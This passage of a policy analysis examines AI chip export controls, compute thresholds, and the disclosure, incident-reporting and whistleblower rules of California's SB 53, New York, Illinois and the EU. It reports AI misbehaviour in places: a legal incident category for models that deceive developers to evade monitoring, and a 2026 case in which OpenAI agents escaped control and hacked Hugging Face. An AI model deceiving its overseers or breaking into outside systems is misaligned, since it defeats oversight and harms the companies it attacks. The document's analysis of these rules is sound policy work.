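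If the charges are accurate, the case shows why a licence alone isn't enough. On paper, the buyer was a fast-growing cloud company in a friendly country. A location check could have revealed servers leaving for China, and the November rule would now cover the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled AI chips are very rough. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that controlled chips reach forbidden users, but purchase records can't show how many chips got through unrecorded. BIS did not quantify the rental problem when it issued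 the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

### Efficiency and distillation

A developer with worse chips can compensate by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 rules did not adequately account for this method, which is wasteful but works. The rules also relied on a limit on how fast chips could exchange data, which manufacturers could get around by selling chips with adjustable speeds.

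Better training methods also help developers with fewer chips. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. A developer with a quarter of its rival's chips would then reach the same level 16 months later, so the chip shortage would delay the capability without preventing it.

Distillation can shorten the delay. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer still needs chips, but it can skip much of the expensive work that went into the stronger model. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the developer only needs an account to use the stronger model.

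On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

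Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither claim is backed by a measurement. If the official is right, American developers could slow their Chinese rivals more by policing accounts on their own services than Congress could by tightening chip rules. Either way, distillation copies abilities that another model already has, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

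Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. This suggests that any delay the controls cause is more likely to be months than decades, but it doesn't show whether they work, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them.

### Safety or national advantage

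The politicians behind these rules mostly talk about competition. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar praises the November rule because it will help "protect America's lead in the AI race". The customer checks have the same aim, since they cover whether a customer is Chinese but not whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities.

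A rule with that aim could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing their developers also delays when anyone can download a model with a given dangerous skill. If such a model would add $4 billion of expected harm a year, a three-month delay would avoid about $1 billion in total, and perhaps more if defenders used the time to repair software or stockpile vaccines. Records of who holds large numbers of chips would also help governments verify each other's compliance if they ever agreed to limit training.

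However, the controls do not restrict the most capable models, because American companies build them. An accident with one of those models would be just as likely, or more likely if the race encouraged the companies to hurry. The controls also do not stop a criminal from using a model that is already online, and they give China a reason to build its own chips, which American officials could not count or track. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing has called the bills a threat to global supply chains. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that closing the loopholes would probably limit American innovation too.

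The H200 policy shows how far the two aims can diverge. Selling those chips earns money for an American company, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have, which helps it develop better frontier models. A government mainly concerned about dangerous models would need a strong reason to allow them.

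There is stronger evidence that chip controls shift national advantage than that they reduce catastrophic risk. They probably provide some extra time, but nobody has shown how much, or that anyone is using it well.

A customer check designed for safety would apply to customers of every nationality and start at a much higher threshold. On the same assumptions as before, performing 10^26 operations in three months takes roughly 32,000 H200s. Very few customers rent that many, so a cloud provider could realistically ask each one what it was training and how it would test the result. The check would miss developers that own their data centres, and only a duty on the developers themselves can cover those.

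## Deciding which developers the rules cover

Thousands of companies, universities and hobbyists train AI models, but very few of those models could contribute to a catastrophe. The upper estimate given earlier for complying with New York's law was $283,000 per developer in the first year. At that rate, compliance would cost about $2.3 million in total if the law covered eight companies and $283 million if it covered 1,000 developers, with nearly all of the larger sum spent on models that could not contribute to a catastrophe.

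A threshold avoids most of this cost by exempting every developer below it, but it is worthwhile only if the dangerous models are above it.

### How to calculate training compute

Most laws set the threshold in training compute. The standard estimate is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

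Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below the threshold of 10^26 in California and New York. The developer would have the EU's full set of duties for this model and, based on this estimate, none in either state.

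The formula covers only pre-training, the main training run. Developers then improve the model with fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The definition published by the California Department of Technology includes both. If these steps added 5% to the compute in the example, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, and the model would exceed California's threshold too.

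Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only the computing used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Later training now makes up 10–20% of the total, according to industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reports that the EU also counts the computing a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise questions such as whether to count a failed run twice and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. A company close to the threshold would have a reason to choose the answers that keep it below.

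### Revenue, universities and official discretion

California, New York and Illinois reserve the heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, such as publishing a report with each new model (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

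New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. California doesn't, but the difference has little practical effect. At the $3 per chip-hour rent assumed in the last section, 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million, far more than a university is likely to spend on one model.

The bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would escape the heavier duties, and so might a developer that releases its model weights for free.

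The EU applies its strictest duties on general-purpose models without a revenue test. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer can try to show otherwise. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. This discretion lets officials correct a bad threshold quickly, but makes it harder for a small company to know in advance whether it must comply. A voluntary US federal scheme from 2026 leaves the choice of covered models entirely to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

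The sponsors of California's law dropped a proposal to let the state's attorney general adjust the definition. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and each year after, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York's regulator can make rules itself, which should be faster.

### How many models and companies are above the thresholds

No official count exists, because most developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates it from parameters and data where it can, and otherwise from test scores. When it checked the test-score method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch AI once estimated 6.4 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but by May 2026 its database listed the model at above 10^26.

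The table combines these estimates with two forecasts, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Threshold | Models identified | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 33 in mid-2025; about 18 in May 2026 by CSIS's count | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 (US states) | 3 in May 2026; at least 4 since September | About 30 by the start of 2027; over 200 by 2030 |

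A model that has passed a threshold stays above it, so the count can't really have fallen from 33 to 18. The two counts probably differ in how uncertain cases were treated. The fourth model above 10^26 is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest estimate so far, about 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data.

The 33 models came from 12 companies, including Mistral in France and Huawei in China. For the higher threshold, CSIS names only OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says California's law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also says that no model had reached 10^26, so its list is best read as a guess about which companies will qualify. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 conflicts with the claim that no model had reached the threshold.

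The state laws cover very few companies, and the number of models known to exceed 10^26 operations of training compute has grown more slowly than forecasters expected. Even Epoch AI's conservative scenario projected about ten by 2027. Missing data explains some of the gap, since about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. Developers also changed their approach to pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT model used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025.

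### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter. More compute predictably reduces a model's errors, and models with fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model is more useful to criminals, and more people rely on it, so its failures do more damage. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts developers with little money.

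The greatest advantage of a compute threshold is probably that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. The developer therefore knows its duties early, and the regulator gets some warning. A cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the developer's code or data. In their yearly review, California's officials must consider whether the definition is simple, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies, and whether outsiders can verify this.

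Heim and Koessler argue that compute should only select models for closer examination, and that test results should then determine what precautions each model needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this two-stage system as the light-touch option. Without a first filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

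When the first stage is light, covering a harmless model means some unnecessary testing and paperwork for its developer, while a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may get no scrutiny at all. This favours a fairly low threshold for disclosure and testing, and a much more demanding standard for stopping a release.

### What compute thresholds miss

The policy analyst Dean Ball made the main case against compute thresholds in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Compute costs money, so developers constantly look for ways to use less of it, with or without regulation. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

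*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. Ball thinks this leaves regulators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities without oversight. If they leave it unchanged, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under the rule.

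Anthropic has provided the best evidence for the first half of this argument. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The figure includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the disclosure covers only "most" models.

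Models below the threshold can fall outside the law even if their developer is covered. California requires a developer to report serious incidents involving its frontier models but only encourages reports about its other models. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

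Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be cheap if the revenue test stayed in place. Even if all 12 companies from the 2025 list had to comply, the first-year cost would be about $3.4 million, using the same estimate as before. The number of companies would grow, but the revenue test would keep out most start-ups. A lower threshold would still go out of date, though later than a higher one.

Efficiency gains also weaken the chip controls in the last section. backslashN worries that if dangerous models need so little computing, someone could train them on groups of chips too small to monitor. On the last section's assumptions, performing 10^25 operations in three months takes about 3,200 H200 chips, which are much easier to hide than the 32,000 needed for 10^26.

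A second problem is that computing used after pre-training can also improve a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, although its training compute hasn't changed. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model at the EU threshold would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

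Distillation creates a similar gap, because a distilled model takes far less computing to train than the original. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS thinks the legislators were reacting to DeepSeek's cheap and capable R1 model. They later removed the clause. CSIS sees some sense in removing it, since developers could find other ways to make small models powerful, and a rule that named only distillation would miss those methods.

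Small biology models are harder to cover. A specialised model could help design a pathogen even if it couldn't write an essay. Epoch AI found no biology model trained with more than 10^25 operations. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

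Lowering California's threshold to 10^23 wouldn't have the same effect, because the state's definition of a frontier model requires broad training data and general abilities. A model that only designs proteins is exempt however much computing it used. A biology rule needs its own definition, and because it would affect many academic laboratories, a mistake would do much more harm. DNA screening has gaps, but it avoids this problem by checking what somebody tries to make.

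### Testing abilities or regulating the company

A capability threshold applies once a model can do something dangerous, such as complete the simulated network attack that Anterola and colleagues propose as a trigger for extra safeguards. What a model can do is much closer to what regulators care about than the number of operations used to train it. The threshold would cover even a small distilled model if it were dangerous, and would exempt harmless models of any size.

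However, a rule based on capabilities depends on somebody testing the model first, and a poor test can miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Dangerous behaviour may also appear during training, before anyone has run the tests. These problems are serious when a capability test decides who is covered, but much less so when it decides what a covered company must do, because the law can then require the company to test.

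In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulation should target uses of AI instead of models. Harm depends on how people use a model, they say, so compute and model size are poor proxies for it. Regulating uses makes sense for hiring or lending, where the user is a business that a regulator can inspect. But such rules do little to stop somebody planning a mass murder, who won't comply with them.

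Rules on uses can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill that covered AI systems involved in any decision that materially affected access to a job. On their reading, a small business might have needed a risk management plan before it advertised a vacancy on social media.

They propose regulating the company itself. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Legislators wouldn't have to keep redefining "frontier model", because the list of biggest spenders changes much more slowly than training methods do. The rule could also cover dangers that no single model creates, such as a company guarding a powerful training method badly, failing to notice a saboteur on its staff, or running hundreds of small models together as one system.

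A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat linked firms as one, and very few firms are large enough to need watching. More seriously, a spending test misses dangerous models from developers that spend less. If models well behind the frontier became able to help make a biological weapon, the $1 billion test would exempt many of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in defending likely targets.

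They also discuss a hybrid that looks more practical, in which the law would apply to all of a developer's risky activities, including those that involve smaller models, once it has trained one model above a compute threshold. A company with one model above 10^26 operations would have to report a serious incident with any of its models. Michigan legislators have proposed another combination. Their bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computing, but only if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. The bill would therefore cover a relatively cheap model from a rich company but not the same model from a start-up.

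None of these company tests replaces the EU's power to designate a small model from a small developer. That power is most useful as an exception, because if officials had to use it often, the threshold would do little to determine which models the rules cover.

### Whether firms stay small to avoid the rules

Any threshold gives firms just below it a reason to stay there. Brookings notes that critics expect companies to respond to California's law by training their models with just under 10^26 operations or arranging their business to avoid reaching $500 million in revenue.

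The best-known evidence on how size thresholds affect innovation comes from France, where firms with 50 or more employees have to set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow stricter rules on redundancies. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used administrative records and patents to study firms near that size. The share of firms that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than others did when demand for their products rose, apparently because growth would have taken them over it.

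The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data. They estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by more than 5%. The lost innovation was mainly minor improvements. A firm with a major invention could expect to grow well past 50 employees, so the threshold did little to discourage it from innovating.

This result probably applies only weakly to the revenue test. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on the $283,000 of compliance work, so it would make no sense to turn away customers to avoid that cost. Frontier developers are also more like the French firms with major inventions, since a better model can be worth billions. The incentive to stay below the threshold would be stronger if the law added costly audits or long delays before release, or if it applied to much smaller companies,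 as the EU's threshold can.

Ball noticed that compute differs from staff numbers because AI developers already want to use less of it, so a threshold rewards them for something they would do anyway. Firms generally want to grow, so the French firms gave something up by staying small. The likely harm is also different. France lost some innovation, but if a developer reached the same ability with less compute, the harm would be that the public lost oversight of it, at no loss to the developer.

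No study has yet shown that developers deliberately keep models just under 10^26, and secrecy about training makes this hard to check. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models, so its disclosure isn't evidence of avoidance. The hybrid rule would remove most of the incentive to stay under the threshold, because a company with one model above it would gain nothing by keeping its next one below.

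## Safety disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection

The state laws mostly require covered developers to disclose information. A developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state by a deadline. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which matters most when a company would rather not disclose them.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, while a late one leaves the public exposed. California's SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions but requiring them to disclose the evidence, which legislators can use to write later rules. The value of disclosure depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

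### Publishing a framework and following it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

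SB 53 specifies which topics a developer's framework must address but leaves the substance to the developer. A developer could set its danger threshold too high for any model to reach and still have a valid framework. It can also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated abilities and verified compliance.

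That criticism is a little too harsh, because a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty. In a report for AEI, John Bailey values the state laws partly because they hold developers to these frameworks. But the penalty also makes precise promises risky, because it is much easier to prove that a developer broke a promise to "run test X before every release" than a promise of "appropriate testing".

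### Reporting an incident

California defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

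The definition leaves out some alarming events. For example, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, this law wouldn't require the developer to report it until someone was hurt.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the model was being used internally. New York's form has the same four items, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

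California's office must review each report and can pass it to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies. SB 53 doesn't give the office power to inspect a developer's computers or order a repair. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. This is a serious omission for AI agents. To find out why an agent broke into another company's system, an investigator needs the agent's instructions, a log of its actions and the exact version of the model. A developer could delete all three in the ordinary course of business.

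### Four sets of rules compared

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law copy much of California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to have been designed as a set, with Illinois adding independent audits. A developer can therefore write one framework for all three states.

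The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. The public gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risk.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
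|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers of the framework | The public | The public | The public | AI Office |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2–15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
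| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which is earlier than the table suggests, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Levi and colleagues describe a similar trigger in Illinois. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its internal inquiry. New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident, so it could close much of the gap LaRoche describes without a new law.

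The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured.

The fines differ far more than the duties do. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The American fines are too small by themselves to deter a large developer, though they could still matter through bad publicity or if a court counted many violations separately.

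### Protecting staff who speak up

Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does, but may have a lot to lose by reporting it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to either sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from those terms.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month and share the reports with directors every quarter,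 except that a director accused in a report does not receive it. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

These protections are strong but cover only the very few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

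California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, including SB 53. They are therefore least protected when a company does something dangerous but legal, which may be common under a law that lets developers write their own rules. A safety researcher who worries about an accident that could kill 20 people has a similar problem, because SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

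Illinois goes further on internal reporting than California or New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act adds no whistleblower protection, but the state's labour law already covers workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protects an ordinary engineer better than California's specialised law does. Extending California's protection to everyone who works for a frontier developer would cost little, because a company pays only if it retaliates.

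### What the first year produced

The duty to publish has worked in the basic sense that major developers have frameworks online. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the duty began. But as the legislature noted, the major companies had already been publishing such documents voluntarily, so the law mainly made them binding.

The first prominent dispute over a binding framework came within weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. The attorney general doesn't appear to have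 announced a penalty in this case or any other under SB 53. Outsiders could make the accusation only because the framework was public, but its vague wording left OpenAI room to dispute it.

Incident reporting failed a much bigger test in 2026, when companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which they had lost control of a model. In the best known, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, as the last section described. But even with a lower compute threshold, a break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would count only if the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

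GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation either, or make developers routinely share lessons with each other. The public learned about the year's incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies the agents had breached, and the AI firms' own announcements.

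The public doesn't know how many incident reports California has received, because SB 53 keeps them out of public records and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan considers it unclear whether any incident in the past year had to be reported.

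In December she introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure requirement matters more for prevention. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so even the lower threshold would have missed it. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an expert report for Newsom also recommends wider incident reporting and minimum standards set by the state instead of the companies.

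### When publicity changes behaviour

The best evidence that publicity can replace expensive enforcement comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a set amount, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cutoff with the neighbours of those fined just below it. Violations were about equally bad in both groups of fined workplaces, but generally only those above the cutoff got a press release, so a difference between their neighbours was probably due to the publicity.

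After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, inspections found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have complied mainly because they feared how their own workers would respond.

OSHA's press releases worked under conditions that AI regulation only partly shares. Inspectors had already established the violation, local readers could understand a missing guard rail, and there were many similar employers nearby to deter. SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight companies, so a press release about one could deter at most seven others. And hardly any reader of a 60-page framework can tell whether its threshold for biological risk is reasonable.

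AI companies do worry about their reputation with business customers, investors and researchers who could easily find another job. Publicity is most likely to affect them when the breach is simple to state, for example that a company promised a test and skipped it, or reported an incident three weeks late. A legislature could make the same disclosure duty more useful by requiring a standard form with a few checkable entries: which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, for how long, who ran them and what result would have stopped the release. Auditors would also have to verify the answers.

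California's incident reports are confidential, so they can't work through publicity. Because there are so few companies, even an anonymised summary may have to leave out most of the useful detail. The reports can reduce risk only if the officials who receive them analyse them and warn others.

### What aviation learned from near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

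The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in confidential reports of errors and near misses, now around 100,000 a year. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts remove names and issue alerts about hazards. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

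It is hard to say how many lives aviation's incident reporting system has saved. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, training and navigation improved too, and there was no comparable country without such a system to measure against. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't show whether a type of error is becoming more common. The case for the system is that it regularly finds specific hazards that someone can fix, at a small cost compared with a crash.

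California's law has little in common with this design. Its reporting requirements mostly apply only after injury or disaster. The law offers no protection for candid reports and gives other developers no prompt account of what went wrong. Pilots would call the Hugging Face break-in a near miss, and other companies were running similar agents.

GovAI recommends handling AI incidents more as aviation does. Developers would have to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data and fix the failures. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and regulators would pilot a safe harbour for companies that report early and candidly.

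There would be far fewer reports than in aviation, so each could get much more attention. In the following example, every figure except the lawyer's hourly wage is invented. Suppose California received 60 near-miss reports a year and spent 200 hours investigating each, for a total of 12,000 hours. That would take about seven investigators, who might cost $1.4 million. If the companies spent as many hours at the $100.61 lawyer's wage used earlier, they would pay another $1.2 million. The programme would cover its cost if it prevented one $1 billion disaster about every 380 years. The rule is cheap even if nobody learns anything from most reports, but it requires the state to employ people who understand the technology.

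Without those people, reports filed under the same duty would go unread. According to LawAI, a federal bill, GAAIA, would impose similar transparency and reporting duties and authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre that would administer them. Sharing reports would also help the states, which will otherwise each analyse reports on the same few companies separately. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

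### Paying whistleblowers

Rewards give employees a reason to speak up, while protection only limits what they lose by doing so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, more than either auditors or the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, forced out or moved to a different role.

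The healthcare comparison isn't an experiment, and fraud there may be easier for staff to see. Stronger evidence comes from a 2010 law under which the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already covered by state whistleblower laws. They estimate that the new law made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely.

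The SEC's formula for whistleblower awards wouldn't transfer well to SB 53. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a single violation would never qualify under the SEC's rule. Even an award of 30% would be only $300,000, which is little to someone whose stock in an AI company is worth several million. To offer large enough awards, a state would need either much larger fines or a separate fund.

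Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Investigators can check a fraud tip against financial records, but experts may disagree about an employee's warning of what a model might do. It would be safer to start by rewarding proof of something definite, such as a concealed incident or a falsified test result.

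### Paperwork, secrets and candour

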